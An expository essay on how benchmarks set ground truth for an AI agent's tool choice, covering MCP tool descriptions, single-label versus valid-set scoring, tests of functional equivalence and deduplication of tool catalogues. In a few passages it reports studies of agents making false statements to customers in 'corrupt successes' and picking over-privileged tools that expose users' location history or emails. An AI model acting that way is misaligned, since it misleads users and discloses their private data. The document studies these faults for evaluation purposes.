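# Establishing ground truth for whether an AI agent picked the right tool

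## How an agent chooses a tool and how a benchmark scores the choice

An AI agent is a language model with software attached that lets it act. It looks up a train, edits a database or sends an email by calling a tool, which is a function or online service that takes a structured request and returns a result. When several tools are available, the agent must choose one, a step called tool selection. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how well agents choose. A benchmark is a fixed set of user requests with a ground truth, which is a record of what counts as a correct response. Ground truth is harder to establish for tool selection than for arithmetic, because catalogues often contain several tools that do almost the same job, and the benchmark's builders must decide which of them to accept.

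### What the model reads about a tool

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A developer runs a server, which is a program that publishes a list of tools, and any compatible agent can read the list and call the tools. Under the MCP specification, each tool has a name, an optional plain-language description, and an input schema that lists the tool's parameters, their types and which ones are required. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide uses the same basic format. Its stock example is a function named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and two parameters, location and units.

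The model chooses a tool based on that text. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, showed how much the text matters by renaming tools and parameters to match the names a model tends to produce by itself, without changing the tools themselves. On one benchmark, this raised how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, picked the expected tool from 58.1% to 68.6%.

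The model gets no record of how the tool behaves. Neither format has a field for the price of a call, its usual delay or its failure rate. A developer may include this information in the description, but nothing in the protocol checks that the description is true. MCP does allow optional annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads data or can destroy something. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found no annotations on 58.8% of the 2,766 tools in a random sample.

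A tool can be listed in a catalogue and still not work. Afsar tried to start 400 servers from the official MCP registry, once each and without passwords or keys. Of these, 195 answered, 53 required credentials, and 150 failed to start, though a second attempt might have succeeded for a few. Web services have had the same problem for years. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,853 tools from the marketplace RapidAPI for their dataset ToolBench and kept 3,451 after filtering out the unreliable ones, some of which returned only error pages.

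### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks what the weather will be in Paris tomorrow, and the agent's catalogue includes five weather tools, invented here for illustration.

| Tool | Description the model reads | Parameters | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast` | Daily forecast for a city, up to 7 days ahead | `city`, `date` | Yes |
| `weather_outlook` | Outlook for any location over the next 5 days | `location`, `days` | Yes |
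| `daily_weather` | Temperature, rain and wind for a place on a given day | `place`, `day` | Yes |
| `current_weather` | Current conditions for a city | `city` | No, it covers only the present moment |
| `my_weather` | Forecasts for anywhere, tailored to you | `place`, `date`, `location_history` | Yes, but only with access to the user's location history |

The first step is retrieval, because it is impractical for a model to read thousands of tool definitions before each reply. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation, the definitions in a typical setup with five connected services take up about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn. So a search program, called the retriever, compares the request with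 the catalogue and passes on a shortlist. In Anthropic's version, the model writes the search query, the search covers the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, and by default it returns at most five tools. A search for any tool whose text contains "weather" or "forecast" would match all five tools above, while a search for "weather" alone would miss `get_forecast`.

The model then selects a tool, say `get_forecast`, and fills in the arguments, with "Paris" as the city and tomorrow's date, which it has to work out. It outputs the tool's name and arguments together as one structured message, the tool call. The application around the model, not the model itself, executes the call and returns the result, which may be a temperature and a chance of rain, or an error. The model uses that result to write its reply or make another call.

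Benchmarks score different steps in this process. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, score retrieval alone. Their benchmark, ToolRet, has about 7,600 requests and 43,000 tools, and one of its measures counts a request as a success only if every expected tool appears in the retriever's top ten. Given only the request, the best system they tried succeeded on 34% of requests. MetaTool and RoTBench, the two benchmarks that Lee and colleagues used, score selection by exact match with the expected tool. RoTBench also scores the parameters, but only when the selection was correct, so an agent that calls a different tool with perfect arguments gets no credit for either.

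*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks that check an agent's tool call or its results. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) parses the call and compares its structure with an expected one, and for some tasks it also compares the state of a simulated environment. τ²-Bench inspects a database after the agent finishes and also checks the agent's actions and what it told the user. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the agent's record of actions, its final reply, or the individual claims the reply should contain.

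A single final score combines the effects of every earlier step. When Shi and colleagues replaced ToolBench's hand-picked toolsets with the output of a retriever, GPT-3.5's success rate on one part of the benchmark dropped by 11.4 points to 50.6%. The model was the same, but it had a worse list to choose from. For this reason, *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether the right tool was on the shortlist, whether the model chose it, and whether the call succeeded. Vaghasiya and colleagues similarly propose separate scores for the tool call, task completion and the verified outcome. Both schemes still need somebody to decide which tool was the right one.

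### Why catalogues overlap

Independent developers often build tools that do the same thing. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1.33 million tools from the source code of MCP servers and sorted most of them into 58,915 narrow capabilities. One of these is sending an email through Gmail, for which they found 18 tools from different servers, with names like `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. Of the tools they sorted, 98.5% shared a capability with at least one other tool and 74.1% with at least 20. The sorting is imperfect. In a check on 200 sampled tools, 85% were comparable to another tool drawn from the same capability. The overlap is also uneven, since nearly a quarter of the capabilities had only one tool. Still, an agent with access to the open MCP ecosystem will usually have more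 than one tool to choose from.

Among the 2,756 distinct tools in Afsar's sample, no two from different servers had closely similar names and descriptions. This doesn't show that duplicate services are rare, because Afsar's method compares words and so treats two tools that do the same job under different descriptions as unrelated. A sample of 195 servers would also include few direct competitors. Developers evidently duplicate one another's services without copying one another's text, so a benchmark builder who removes duplicates by comparing text will miss most of the tools that do the same job.

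Benchmark builders add more overlap between tools when they merge datasets. ToolRet combines 34 earlier datasets. Its builders merged identical toolsets, but similar tools from different sources remain, and only the tool named in the original dataset counts as correct. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this "one-to-many problem" but defend the scoring by arguing that one tool is usually the most suitable in real use. For example, a request for news in Chinese favours a search tool with a language setting. This argument holds when the request includes a detail that distinguishes the tools. But a request for tomorrow's weather in Paris gives no reason to choose `get_forecast` over `weather_outlook`, and whoever labelled the request in one dataset had no chance to compare the tools in the other 33.

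BFCL shows how a label that is complete for a few tools can become incomplete when more are added. Its tasks often present only a few candidate functions, and the expected one may well be the only one that fits. Repantis and colleagues pooled the 370 functions from one category of the benchmark into a single catalogue, which then contained both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. They kept the assumption that each request has exactly one correct tool, so choosing the equivalent function counted as an error. By Afsar's count, 16.7% of the distinct tools in the current version of BFCL have a near-duplicate in wording, nearly always in a different task.

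### Requests written backwards from tools

Benchmark builders often choose the tools first and then write requests that those tools could help with. Qin and colleagues drew a few services at random from their collection, gave ChatGPT the documentation and three example requests written by human experts, and had it write new requests that would use those services. For each request, ChatGPT also listed which of the sampled services were relevant. An automatic filter removed any pair that named a service outside the sample, leaving nearly 200,000 pairs of requests and relevant services. Qin and colleagues then used these pairs to train a retriever to recommend services.

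The approach is still in use. *ToolLoop* (2026) describes a "backward derivation" for generating training data, in which the correct calls come first and a language model then writes a request that implies those calls, "neither more nor fewer". The prompt behind one of the tests in *ToolSense* (2026) specifies requests that point to "EXACTLY ONE specific tool". For *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools across many servers, the developers wrote 49 requests by hand and paired each with one correct tool.

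Working backwards from a tool to a request takes little effort, lets the builder cover every tool in the catalogue, and makes it likely that at least one tool can serve each request. It also supplies the label, since the tool that inspired the request becomes the answer. But it cannot establish that no other tool would do. ChatGPT wrote each request for ToolBench from a handful of services, out of more than 16,000. A writer who starts from `get_forecast` and produces the question about Paris has shown that `get_forecast` fits the question, but hasn't checked whether `weather_outlook` or `daily_weather` fits too. Even if a language model is told to write a request that only one tool can satisfy, someone still has to search the catalogue for others to confirm it.

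Qin and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty. In the final test of their agents, they had ChatGPT judge whether the agent completed the request instead of using fixed answers, because a request could be solved in endless ways and the services changed over time. They still kept the labels from the backward procedure in the retriever's training data.

### Labelled tools, valid sets and scoring errors

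The labelled tool is the tool, or combination of tools, that the benchmark records as the correct answer to a request. The valid set is every tool or combination in the catalogue that could fulfil the request. If the question about Paris was originally written for `get_forecast`, then `get_forecast` is the labelled tool. The valid set has four members, because `weather_outlook`, `daily_weather` and `my_weather` can also produce tomorrow's forecast. It would grow if the catalogue gained two tools that could do the job together, such as one that turns a city into map coordinates and another that gives forecasts for coordinates.

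Single-label scoring accepts only the labelled tool. An agent that spread its calls evenly over the three ordinary forecast tools would answer the user correctly every time but be marked correct only a third of the time. This kind of error can occur whenever more than one tool is valid, but how much it distorts real benchmarks has to be measured.

Vaghasiya and colleagues describe such errors by comparing two verdicts on the same run. One comes from the benchmark's evaluator, the program or judge that passes or fails the run. The other comes from human experts who read the whole record, including the tool calls, their results and the final reply, and decide whether the agent achieved what the user wanted. A false negative is a run that the evaluator fails and the experts pass, and a false positive is the reverse. Together, these errors made up 92 of the 496 runs in their audit, or 18.5%.

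In the weather example, a benchmark that accepts only `get_forecast` produces a false negative when an agent calls `weather_outlook` and reports the forecast accurately. A false positive can occur when an agent calls `current_weather` and presents today's temperature as tomorrow's, because a judge that reads only the reply may find it plausible and pass it. A wrong label can also cause a false positive. If a careless writer started from `current_weather` but wrote a question about tomorrow, the benchmark would reward the only tool in the catalogue that cannot answer it.

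`my_weather` is harder to judge. It belongs to the valid set because it can deliver the forecast, but it requires the user's location history, which three other tools don't need to answer the same question. Some experts would pass an agent that called it because the user got the forecast, while others would fail the agent for sharing private data unnecessarily. Until they agree on whether a correct choice only has to work or must also suit the user, nobody can say whether an evaluator is wrong to pass the call.

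## What makes a choice of tool correct

Two experts can agree on everything an agent did when it called `my_weather` and still disagree about whether the call was correct, because they apply different standards. Benchmark builders use four standards and don't always state which one they are using.

### Four standards

Under the easiest standard to apply, a choice is correct if and only if it matches the tool that the benchmark labels as the answer. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the score as the number of steps at which the agent's tool matches the label, divided by the total number of steps. The survey presents this as a measure of whether the agent chose "an appropriate tool", but the formula allows only one label per step, so a second appropriate tool counts as an error.

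Sufficiency requires only that the choice could do the job, which means it belongs to the valid set. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines that set formally. Read literally, the definition includes `get_forecast` together with an email tool that the question doesn't need, so a usable version has to add that no tool in the combination is superfluous. The definition does exclude `current_weather`, which is on the right subject but doesn't cover tomorrow. Tools like that are hard to screen out by comparing texts. *From Relevance to Validity* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,178 tasks for which a search had returned both tools that could do the job and tools that couldn't. In 44% of the tasks, a tool that could do the job and one that couldn't had similarity scores within 0.01 of each other.

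Judging by outcome means evaluating the whole run. The run passes if it ends with what the user wanted, whichever tools the agent called, so a tool choice matters only through its effect on the outcome.

To be appropriate, a tool must be sufficient and also suit the user's constraints, such as cost, permissions, privacy and speed. The same tool can therefore be appropriate in some circumstances and not in others. Dong and colleagues built pairs of tasks that differed in one circumstance and checked whether the same function of the same tool applied to both. The correct choice changed in 62 of 408 pairs (15%). Changing the platform had the largest effect, altering the correct choice in 23 of 73 pairs, while changing the access policy did so in 6 of 64.

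Suppose again that the user asks about tomorrow's weather in Paris and the label is `get_forecast`. The table shows one possible run for each tool. The outcome counts as a success if the agent's reply matches the published forecast.

| Tool called | What happens | Matches label | Sufficient | Successful outcome | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_forecast` | The agent reports the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
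| `weather_outlook` | The agent reports the forecast | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `daily_weather` | The server is down and the agent gives up | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| `current_weather` | The agent reports today's weather as tomorrow's, and the two happen to be the same | No | No | Yes | No |
| `my_weather` | The agent hands over the user's location history and reports the forecast | No | Yes | Yes | No |

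An appropriate tool is always sufficient, by definition. A labelled tool may be neither appropriate nor sufficient, because a careless annotator can record a tool that doesn't work. Success depends on the run as well as the tool, so it can differ from any of the other columns.

### Good choices and good luck

In the `daily_weather` run, the agent picked a tool that could answer the question, but the server was down. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool in its benchmark as sufficient if it can fulfil the request by itself "under non-error conditions", so a dropped connection doesn't make it insufficient. *AI Agent Systems* likewise scores tool choice, execution of the call and recovery from failure separately. On this approach, the agent chose correctly but recovered badly, because it gave up without trying two other suitable forecast tools.

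Decision theorists have long separated the quality of a decision from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, argue that information learned only after a decision is irrelevant to how good the decision was, but they found that people struggle to ignore it. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), including a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. They gave that decision an average rating of 0.85 when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when told that the patient had died, although the risk known beforehand was the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the effect again. An expert who sees the error message while grading an agent's run could easily make the same mistake.

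Baron and Hershey allow outcomes as evidence in two situations. In the first, the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, so a bad result may hint at a bad decision. This applies only weakly to tool calls, because an evaluator with the full record can read the same request, descriptions and earlier results that the model read. In the second, people can learn the odds from a series of similar decisions. If `daily_weather` fails on 40 of 100 calls, the failures don't show that the first call was a mistake, but they give an agent with access to that history a reason to choose something else next time, and they give the operator a reason to remove the tool.

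Luck can also hide a bad choice, as it does in the `current_weather` run. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) tested how far a right answer depends on the agent coming across it. They compared agents' scores when a source contained the correct answer with their scores when a matched source contained a wrong one. In one setting, scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer. A benchmark that checked only final answers would have counted that difference as ability. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found a purer case of luck in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The program that played the customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. Some of these runs passed by accident.

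### What the agent could have known

An agent can also choose badly through no fault of its own because it lacked a fact. Philosophers disagree about what a person ought to do then. *Objective or Subjective 'Ought'?* (Hansson, 2010) distinguishes an objective sense of "ought", which depends on what is true, from a subjective sense, which depends on what the person believes. *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter, 2011) argues that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence available to them. The subjective sense seems to let people escape a duty by failing to believe an inconvenient truth, and the evidence-based view avoids this problem.

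Kiesewetter's case against the objective sense uses an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which. She should clearly give A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug. An agent could face a similar choice between a basic forecast tool and two more detailed ones if it knew that one of the detailed tools sells users' locations but not which one. The basic tool would be the correct choice, but a benchmark that labelled whichever tool was in fact best as correct would mark it wrong.

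The evidence available to an agent choosing a tool is the request, the operator's instructions, the text about each tool and the results of earlier calls. If `weather_outlook` is described as returning five days of weather but returns only today's, an agent's first call to it is correct given the evidence, even though it was the wrong tool. Calling it again for the same purpose is incorrect, because the agent has already seen the result. Zhu and colleagues compiled their valid sets by judging tools from documentation, without running them. They list this as a limitation, and it does limit what the sets show about which tools really work, but it matters less for judging a model that also had only documentation.

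Privacy raises the same issue. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that has to answer a question about the user's calendar. A narrow tool reads only the calendar, while a broader one can find the same answer but may also open the user's emails and files. Both tools are sufficient and produce a successful outcome, so they differ only in appropriateness. In the weather example, the call to `my_weather` was inappropriate on the evidence as well as in fact, because the model could see the `location_history` parameter. If the tool had collected the data secretly, the harm to the user would have been the same, but the developer would have been to blame, not the agent's choice.

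Yang and colleagues call a choice of tool over-privileged if a tool with lower privilege is sufficient at that step and the agent can't yet rule it out. The same broad tool can therefore be the wrong choice at the first step and a defensible one at the fourth, once the agent has seen the narrower tools fail. In practice, their benchmark treats a narrow tool as available until the agent has tried it. This is lenient, since the errors are temporary and a second attempt with the narrow tool might work.

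*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports separately whether the agent chose a high-privilege tool first, whether it used one before trying all the ordinary tools, and whether it used one at all. An agent that turns to a high-privilege tool only after every ordinary tool has failed does well on the first two measures and badly on the third. This is a fault only if the user would rather leave the task undone than have the agent use that tool.

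Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the right end state through a violation. By their count, 27% to 78% of the runs that τ-bench scored as successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. These figures indicate how much misconduct an outcome check can miss, but they aren't rates of inappropriate tool selection, because many of the violations were false statements to customers.

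### Ties and vague requests

Judging by their descriptions, `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook` are tied for the question about Paris. When two tools tie, the agent may choose either. Sufficiency and appropriateness both allow for this because each defines a set of correct tools. Under the rule that Yang and colleagues use, for instance, only a tool with strictly lower privilege can count against a choice, so two equally privileged tools are both acceptable. Match with a single label can't represent a tie.

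*ETOM* (2025), a benchmark for MCP tools, handles ties by grouping tools with equivalent functions into 95 sets and basing its ground truth on those sets. This determines whether a single call was correct, but not whether an agent that picks `get_forecast` every time is biased, because bias is a pattern across many calls.

A vague request can have a different valid set of tools for each reading. If a user asks only "What's the weather like in Paris?", `current_weather` is sufficient if they mean now, but they need a forecast if they are packing for a trip tomorrow. The label reflects whichever reading the benchmark's builder had in mind. The best response may be to ask the user which they mean, but a benchmark that expects a tool call for every request can't reward that.

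Closer review doesn't always produce an answer. Dong and colleagues had two automated judges assess 500 pairs of tasks, then reviewed the unclear ones themselves. They excluded the 38 pairs that were still undecided from the calculation. A benchmark builder can likewise exclude a vague request, rewrite it, or accept any response that fits a reasonable reading of it.

### The argument for a single most appropriate tool

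Shi and colleagues defend ToolRet's single labels with an argument that has four premises:

1. Many tools have similar functions, but in real use people typically choose only the most suitable one.
2. Tools that look alike often differ in ways that matter, such as their parameters or the uses they are meant for.
3. The label from the original dataset identifies the most suitable tool.
4. A good model should be able to tell that tool from the others.

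If all four hold, a system that returns a different tool has made a mistake.

Zhu and colleagues argue that a benchmark with one label per request counts some correct answers as errors. Catalogues assembled from independent sources contain tools that perform the same operation under different names, and they consider any combination of tools that can fully solve a request to be correct. In their example, a user wants a list of historical events from a particular date. The label is `QueryHistoryToday`, so an agent gets no credit for choosing any of four other tools in the catalogue that would do equally well. They estimate that three quarters of the requests they studied have at least one unlabelled alternative.

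Shi and colleagues' first premise is plausible but proves little. A traveller who takes one of two equally good trains would not have been wrong to take the other. Their second premise is often true, but a difference between tools affects correctness only when the request or the situation makes it matter. For example, `get_forecast` covers seven days and `weather_outlook` covers five, but that difference is irrelevant to a question about tomorrow.

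Dong and colleagues found near-identical scores for working and non-working tools, so the demand for fine distinctions is reasonable. These distinctions are between tools that can do the job and tools that can't, and a benchmark that accepts every valid tool tests them just as well as one that accepts a single tool.

The defence therefore depends on the third premise, that the label identifies the most suitable tool. Unless someone compared the candidates, this could be true only by coincidence. Nobody compared them for ToolBench, which supplied 1,100 of ToolRet's requests, because Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write each request from tools picked in advance. Even for a request that involved several tools, ChatGPT was given at most 15 functions, and it listed the relevant ones without ranking them. When it later solved the request, it could use only the sampled functions, and the search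 could stop at the first solution that succeeded.

A label may not reflect a considered choice of tools. In an example that Shi and colleagues use to illustrate their data format, the user wants to find a grocery store near a given address with a good selection of limes. The label lists three tools: one that returns a random pastry recipe containing a chosen ingredient, one that lists food items and their nutrients, and one that searches for "a specific grocery" but has no parameter for an address. Nothing in the documentation suggests that these tools can find a shop by its location, so the label appears to fail even the test of sufficiency. One example can't show how common such labels are, but the human review that Shi and colleagues describe covered the instructions they added to the requests, not the labels.

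The instructions that Shi and colleagues added to the requests may supply the detail that singles out one tool, but that detail may not reflect what the user wanted. Each instruction is a short description, written by GPT-4o, of the kind of tool to look for. With the instructions added, the best retrieval system placed every labelled tool in its top ten for 49% of requests, up from 34%. However, GPT-4o could see the labelled tools when it wrote the instructions, and its prompt told it to bring out their characteristics, so any constraint that appears only in the instruction comes from the label.

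Zhu and colleagues' position has weaknesses too. Under sufficiency, `my_weather` gets full credit even though the user could have had the same forecast without giving up any private data. Their procedure also treats the original label as correct and looks for equivalent tools, so a wrong label can lead to more wrong tools being accepted. For example, if a random pastry recipe counts as the right response to a request for limes, a second recipe tool may count as well.

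Shi and colleagues are right that a correct choice of tool should both work and suit the user. But several tools can be equally appropriate, so before labeling only one as correct, someone has to check for each request that it is better than all the others. Zhu and colleagues recommend still reporting exact matching, alongside a score that credits equivalent tools, because exact matching is useful for reproducing results.

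### When a single label is justified

A single label is fair when the benchmark's builder can say what rules out each of the other tools. The reason is often in the request. If the user asks how strong the wind will be in Paris tomorrow, `daily_weather` is the only tool whose description mentions wind, so an agent that has read the descriptions has a reason to choose it. `get_forecast` may also return wind speeds, but the agent couldn't know that before calling it. If the user instead asks for the forecast but refuses to share their location history, that rules out only `my_weather` and leaves three equally good choices, so a single label would be unfair.

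The constraint can also come from the operator. A company may pay for one weather service and tell its agents to use it. That rule has to appear in the instructions the agent receives during the test, or the agent will lose marks for breaking a rule it was not given.

With a small, closed catalogue, a builder can check every tool and confirm that only one works. The labelled tool is then the only valid choice, until somebody adds another tool. Exact matching also suits some narrower purposes, such as checking whether a software update has changed which tool an agent calls. A lower score in such a test means the agent's behaviour has changed, but not necessarily for the worse.

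## When two tools count as equivalent

A benchmark that accepts every valid tool needs a rule for deciding which tools can replace the labelled one. Two tools are functionally equivalent for a request if either can replace the other without changing what the user gets. Checking this properly takes a lot of work, so benchmark builders mostly use easier checks, which sometimes count tools as equivalent even though they would give the user different things.

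### Five tests

Each test in the table adds a requirement to the one above it, so the strictest comes last. The weather tools are the invented ones from earlier.

| Test | What the two tools must share | A pair that passes this test but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Similar wording or subject | `get_forecast` and `current_weather`, which both report a city's weather but for different times |
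| Operation | The kind of job they do | `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook`, when the user asks about the weather six days from now and `weather_outlook` stops at five |
| Result | The answer to this particular request | `get_forecast` and `my_weather`, which give the same forecast for tomorrow, although `my_weather` also takes the user's location history |
| Side effects | Everything else that the call changes or discloses | Two hotel searches that list the same rooms, when only one returns the code that a booking tool needs |
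| Replacement in a longer task | Whatever the later steps depend on | None, because this is the last test |

A tool and an exact copy of it would pass all five tests on any request. Few other pairs would.

Similar descriptions show little more than that two tools share a subject. MetaTool, a 2023 benchmark with 199 tools, includes a group of questions about tools with overlapping functions. Lee and colleagues give the example of its Sudoku and tic-tac-toe tools. Both are grid games, but a user who asked for one would not accept the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the expected tool on 75.6% of these questions. Because MetaTool scores by exact match, some of the answers marked wrong may have been equally good.

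In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) took 4,500 cases in which an agent had missed a required tool call and had four language models judge whether another call had achieved the same effect. The models judged that one had in 1.8% of cases on tasks built around tools with very similar descriptions, and in 9.8% on tasks built around tools from the same server. The sample included only failures, so these rates don't show how common equivalence is in general, but they suggest that similar wording is a poor sign of it.

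The operation test is stricter but still doesn't account for where the work ends up. *ETOM* used a language model to find all the tools that could fulfil a request, and the prompt includes a worked example in which the user wants a new git repository. The example's answer accepts both a GitHub tool and a GitLab tool. Both create a repository, and either would suit someone starting alone from scratch. But if the user's team works on GitHub, the GitLab tool puts the project on another company's service, where colleagues may not have accounts.

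In their instructions for judging equivalence, Kamiński and colleagues define two calls as having the same effect if "an external observer could not tell the reference path from the alternative". Both calls must retrieve the same fact, create the same record or make the same change to stored data. This definition would count creating a repository on GitLab and creating one on GitHub as different, because they produce different records.

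The last test matters when one tool's output feeds another. If the user also wants a pull request opened on GitHub, a GitLab repository makes the next step impossible. Differences in format are usually less serious, because the agent reads each result before it writes the next call and can convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, for example. But it can't supply a booking code that the first tool never returned. Whether one tool can replace another is therefore hard to judge from a catalogue, which often contains little information about outputs. *ETOM* builds its chains of tools using outputs that a small language model predicts from each tool's name, description and inputs.

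### Why equivalence depends on the request

Whether two tools are equivalent can depend on the request. For example, `get_forecast` and `weather_outlook` are interchangeable for tomorrow's weather but not for next week's, so a claim that they are equivalent needs to specify the requests it covers. A benchmark builder can omit this only if the tools behave alike on every request in the benchmark.

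Even if tool A matches B and B matches C, A may not match C, because the two matches may hold for different requests. Suppose the catalogue gains a sixth tool, `city_weather`, which gives the weather for a city now and over the next five days. It can replace `current_weather` for a question about this afternoon's temperature and `weather_outlook` for a question about tomorrow. But `current_weather` and `weather_outlook` can't replace each other for either question.

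Similarity scores have the same problem even when the request doesn't change, because two tool descriptions can each be close to a third but have little to do with each other. To compare descriptions, a program usually converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow. Texts with related meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. A score of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If A and B are 37 degrees apart, and B and C are too, then A and C may be as much as 74 degrees apart, which is a similarity of only 0.28.

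If tools A and B return identical answers to a request, and so do B and C, then A and C do too. But in practice nearly every builder has to accept answers or descriptions that are only close enough, and then A can match B and B can match C without A matching C.

### Removing or merging similar tools

The simplest way to deal with overlap between tools is to remove it. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for doing this at scale. The framework uses language models to invent tools and tasks, mainly as training data for agents, and the released dataset has 73,883 tools. The procedure first deletes exact copies within each field, such as finance or healthcare. It then computes embeddings for the remaining tools and links every pair with a similarity of at least 0.85. When two tools are linked only to each other, it keeps one at random. In larger groups, it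 repeatedly removes the tool with the most links, recounting after each removal, until no remaining tools are linked.

Under the rule for larger groups, if `city_weather` is linked to both `current_weather` and `weather_outlook`, which are not linked to each other, the procedure deletes `city_weather`. The remaining two tools do different jobs, so a label can name one without the other being equally correct. But the catalogue loses its most versatile tool. In smaller groups, random choice may likewise discard the better of two tools.

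Castellani and colleagues say their own data doesn't need this step. They group the tools into environments of roughly 10 to 14, and each task draws on only one environment, so a competing tool in another environment can't interfere. They also found that only 9% of their comparisons exceeded the 0.85 threshold. Like Afsar's comparison of wording, this result is better evidence against copied text than against duplicated functions.

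A builder can also merge overlapping tools instead of deleting some of them. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built *El Agente Forjador*, a system of agents that write their own tools for quantum chemistry, which uses quantum mechanics to calculate the properties of molecules. Agents working on separate tasks tend to write similar tools, so the system includes an optimizer that can combine tools whose functions overlap. Zhang and colleagues left this feature off in their benchmark runs because the toolsets were too small for merging to be worth the overhead, so their scores don't show how well it works.

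Quantum chemistry shows why merging tools is difficult. Many of the tasks require geometry optimization, which means finding the arrangement of a molecule's atoms that has the lowest energy. Some specify an approximation called Hartree–Fock, while the marking scheme for others suggests a different one called B3LYP. One agent might write a tool that takes a molecule's text formula, builds a three-dimensional structure and optimizes it with Hartree–Fock. Another might write a tool that takes existing coordinates, optimizes them with B3LYP and then checks the result by calculating vibrations. The tools overlap, but each does things the other doesn't. Either might work if a request supplies both the formula and the coordinates and leaves the method open, but most requests would suit only one of them.

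Deleting either tool would remove an ability. Merging them into one tool, with options for the input and the method, keeps both abilities, but the agent still has to choose between them when it fills in the arguments. A benchmark that scores only tool selection would no longer measure whether it chose well.

The results are also hard to compare. For one set of reactions, Zhang and colleagues give full credit to a calculated energy change within 2 kilocalories per mole of the reference value. Two tools could both meet that standard and differ by nearly 4 kilocalories per mole if one value is too high and the other too low. Half the score for each task depends on whether the agent followed a sound method, so an agent may earn different scores with two tools that return the same number.

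Removing overlap makes single labels fair, but it also makes the catalogue unlike the ones agents actually face. Testing an agent with one tool for sending email through Gmail doesn't show how it would choose among the 18 that Tang and colleagues found. A catalogue without equivalent tools also can't be used to measure favouritism between them. *ETOM* makes a similar criticism of ToolHop, an earlier benchmark whose tasks avoid functional overlap by design.

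### Accepting any member of a set

The second approach keeps the overlapping tools and changes the scoring. *ETOM* has 2,375 tools from 491 MCP servers and groups interchangeable ones into "equal function sets". When several tools could serve a request, an agent passes if it picks any member of the right set. *ETOM* builds these sets by working first from the tools and then from the requests.

1. For each tool, a program finds up to ten others whose descriptions have a similarity above 0.8.
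2. A language model looks at each of these pairs and decides whether the two tools are functionally equivalent.
3. A standard algorithm called Union–Find joins the approved pairs into groups. If the model approves A with B and B with C, all three go into one set. This produced 145 candidate sets.
4. For each request, a search returns the ten most relevant tools, and GPT-4.1 selects every one that could fulfil the request.
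5. Human validators compare these selections with the candidate sets and examine the borderline cases, especially tools from different platforms. After this step, 95 sets remained.

The third step carries the risk described above. Given the two approved pairs, it would put `current_weather` and `weather_outlook` in one set because each is paired with `city_weather`, even if no one compared them directly. Castellani and colleagues' procedure would keep them distinct. Neither rule is right in every case. Joining pairs helps when many tools do the same job, because it can connect a group of 18 even though the program checks at most ten neighbours of each tool.

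The fourth and fifth steps exist partly to catch bad groupings. In one case, the first pass grouped two tools named `list_note`, one for the note-taking service Notion and one for its competitor HackMD. The tools had similar descriptions and performed the same operation, but the test request asked for the user's documents in HackMD, so the validators rejected the Notion tool. They formed a new set from HackMD's `list_note` and `list_document` tools, which belonged together despite their different names.

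The correction is right for that request. But a user with accounts on both services who asks only to see their notes might want either tool or both, so no single fixed set works for every wording. *ETOM* handles this with a rule for writing requests: a request must name the platform if the function is closely tied to one, as pull requests are to GitHub, and must not name it if the function is generic, such as creating a document. For longer tasks that span several servers, *ETOM* looks up the alternatives to each expected tool and can have three language models vote on whether each alternative suits the request.

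The same benchmark has an easier level with 781 requests, where only the labelled tool counts as correct. These requests name the platform, which rules out most alternatives, but a request that names HackMD could still leave `list_note` and `list_document` as equally good answers.

Even with several tools accepted, the best system scored 60% on the harder level, against 81% on the easier one, though the harder requests are also vaguer. The candidate sets make scoring quick and repeatable, because a program only has to check whether the agent's choice is in the set. Most of the work falls on whoever compiles the sets. The validators spent ten hours on this in total, or about four minutes per set if they looked at all 145. That is enough time to read some descriptions but not to open accounts and try the tools.

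### Listing alternatives for each required effect

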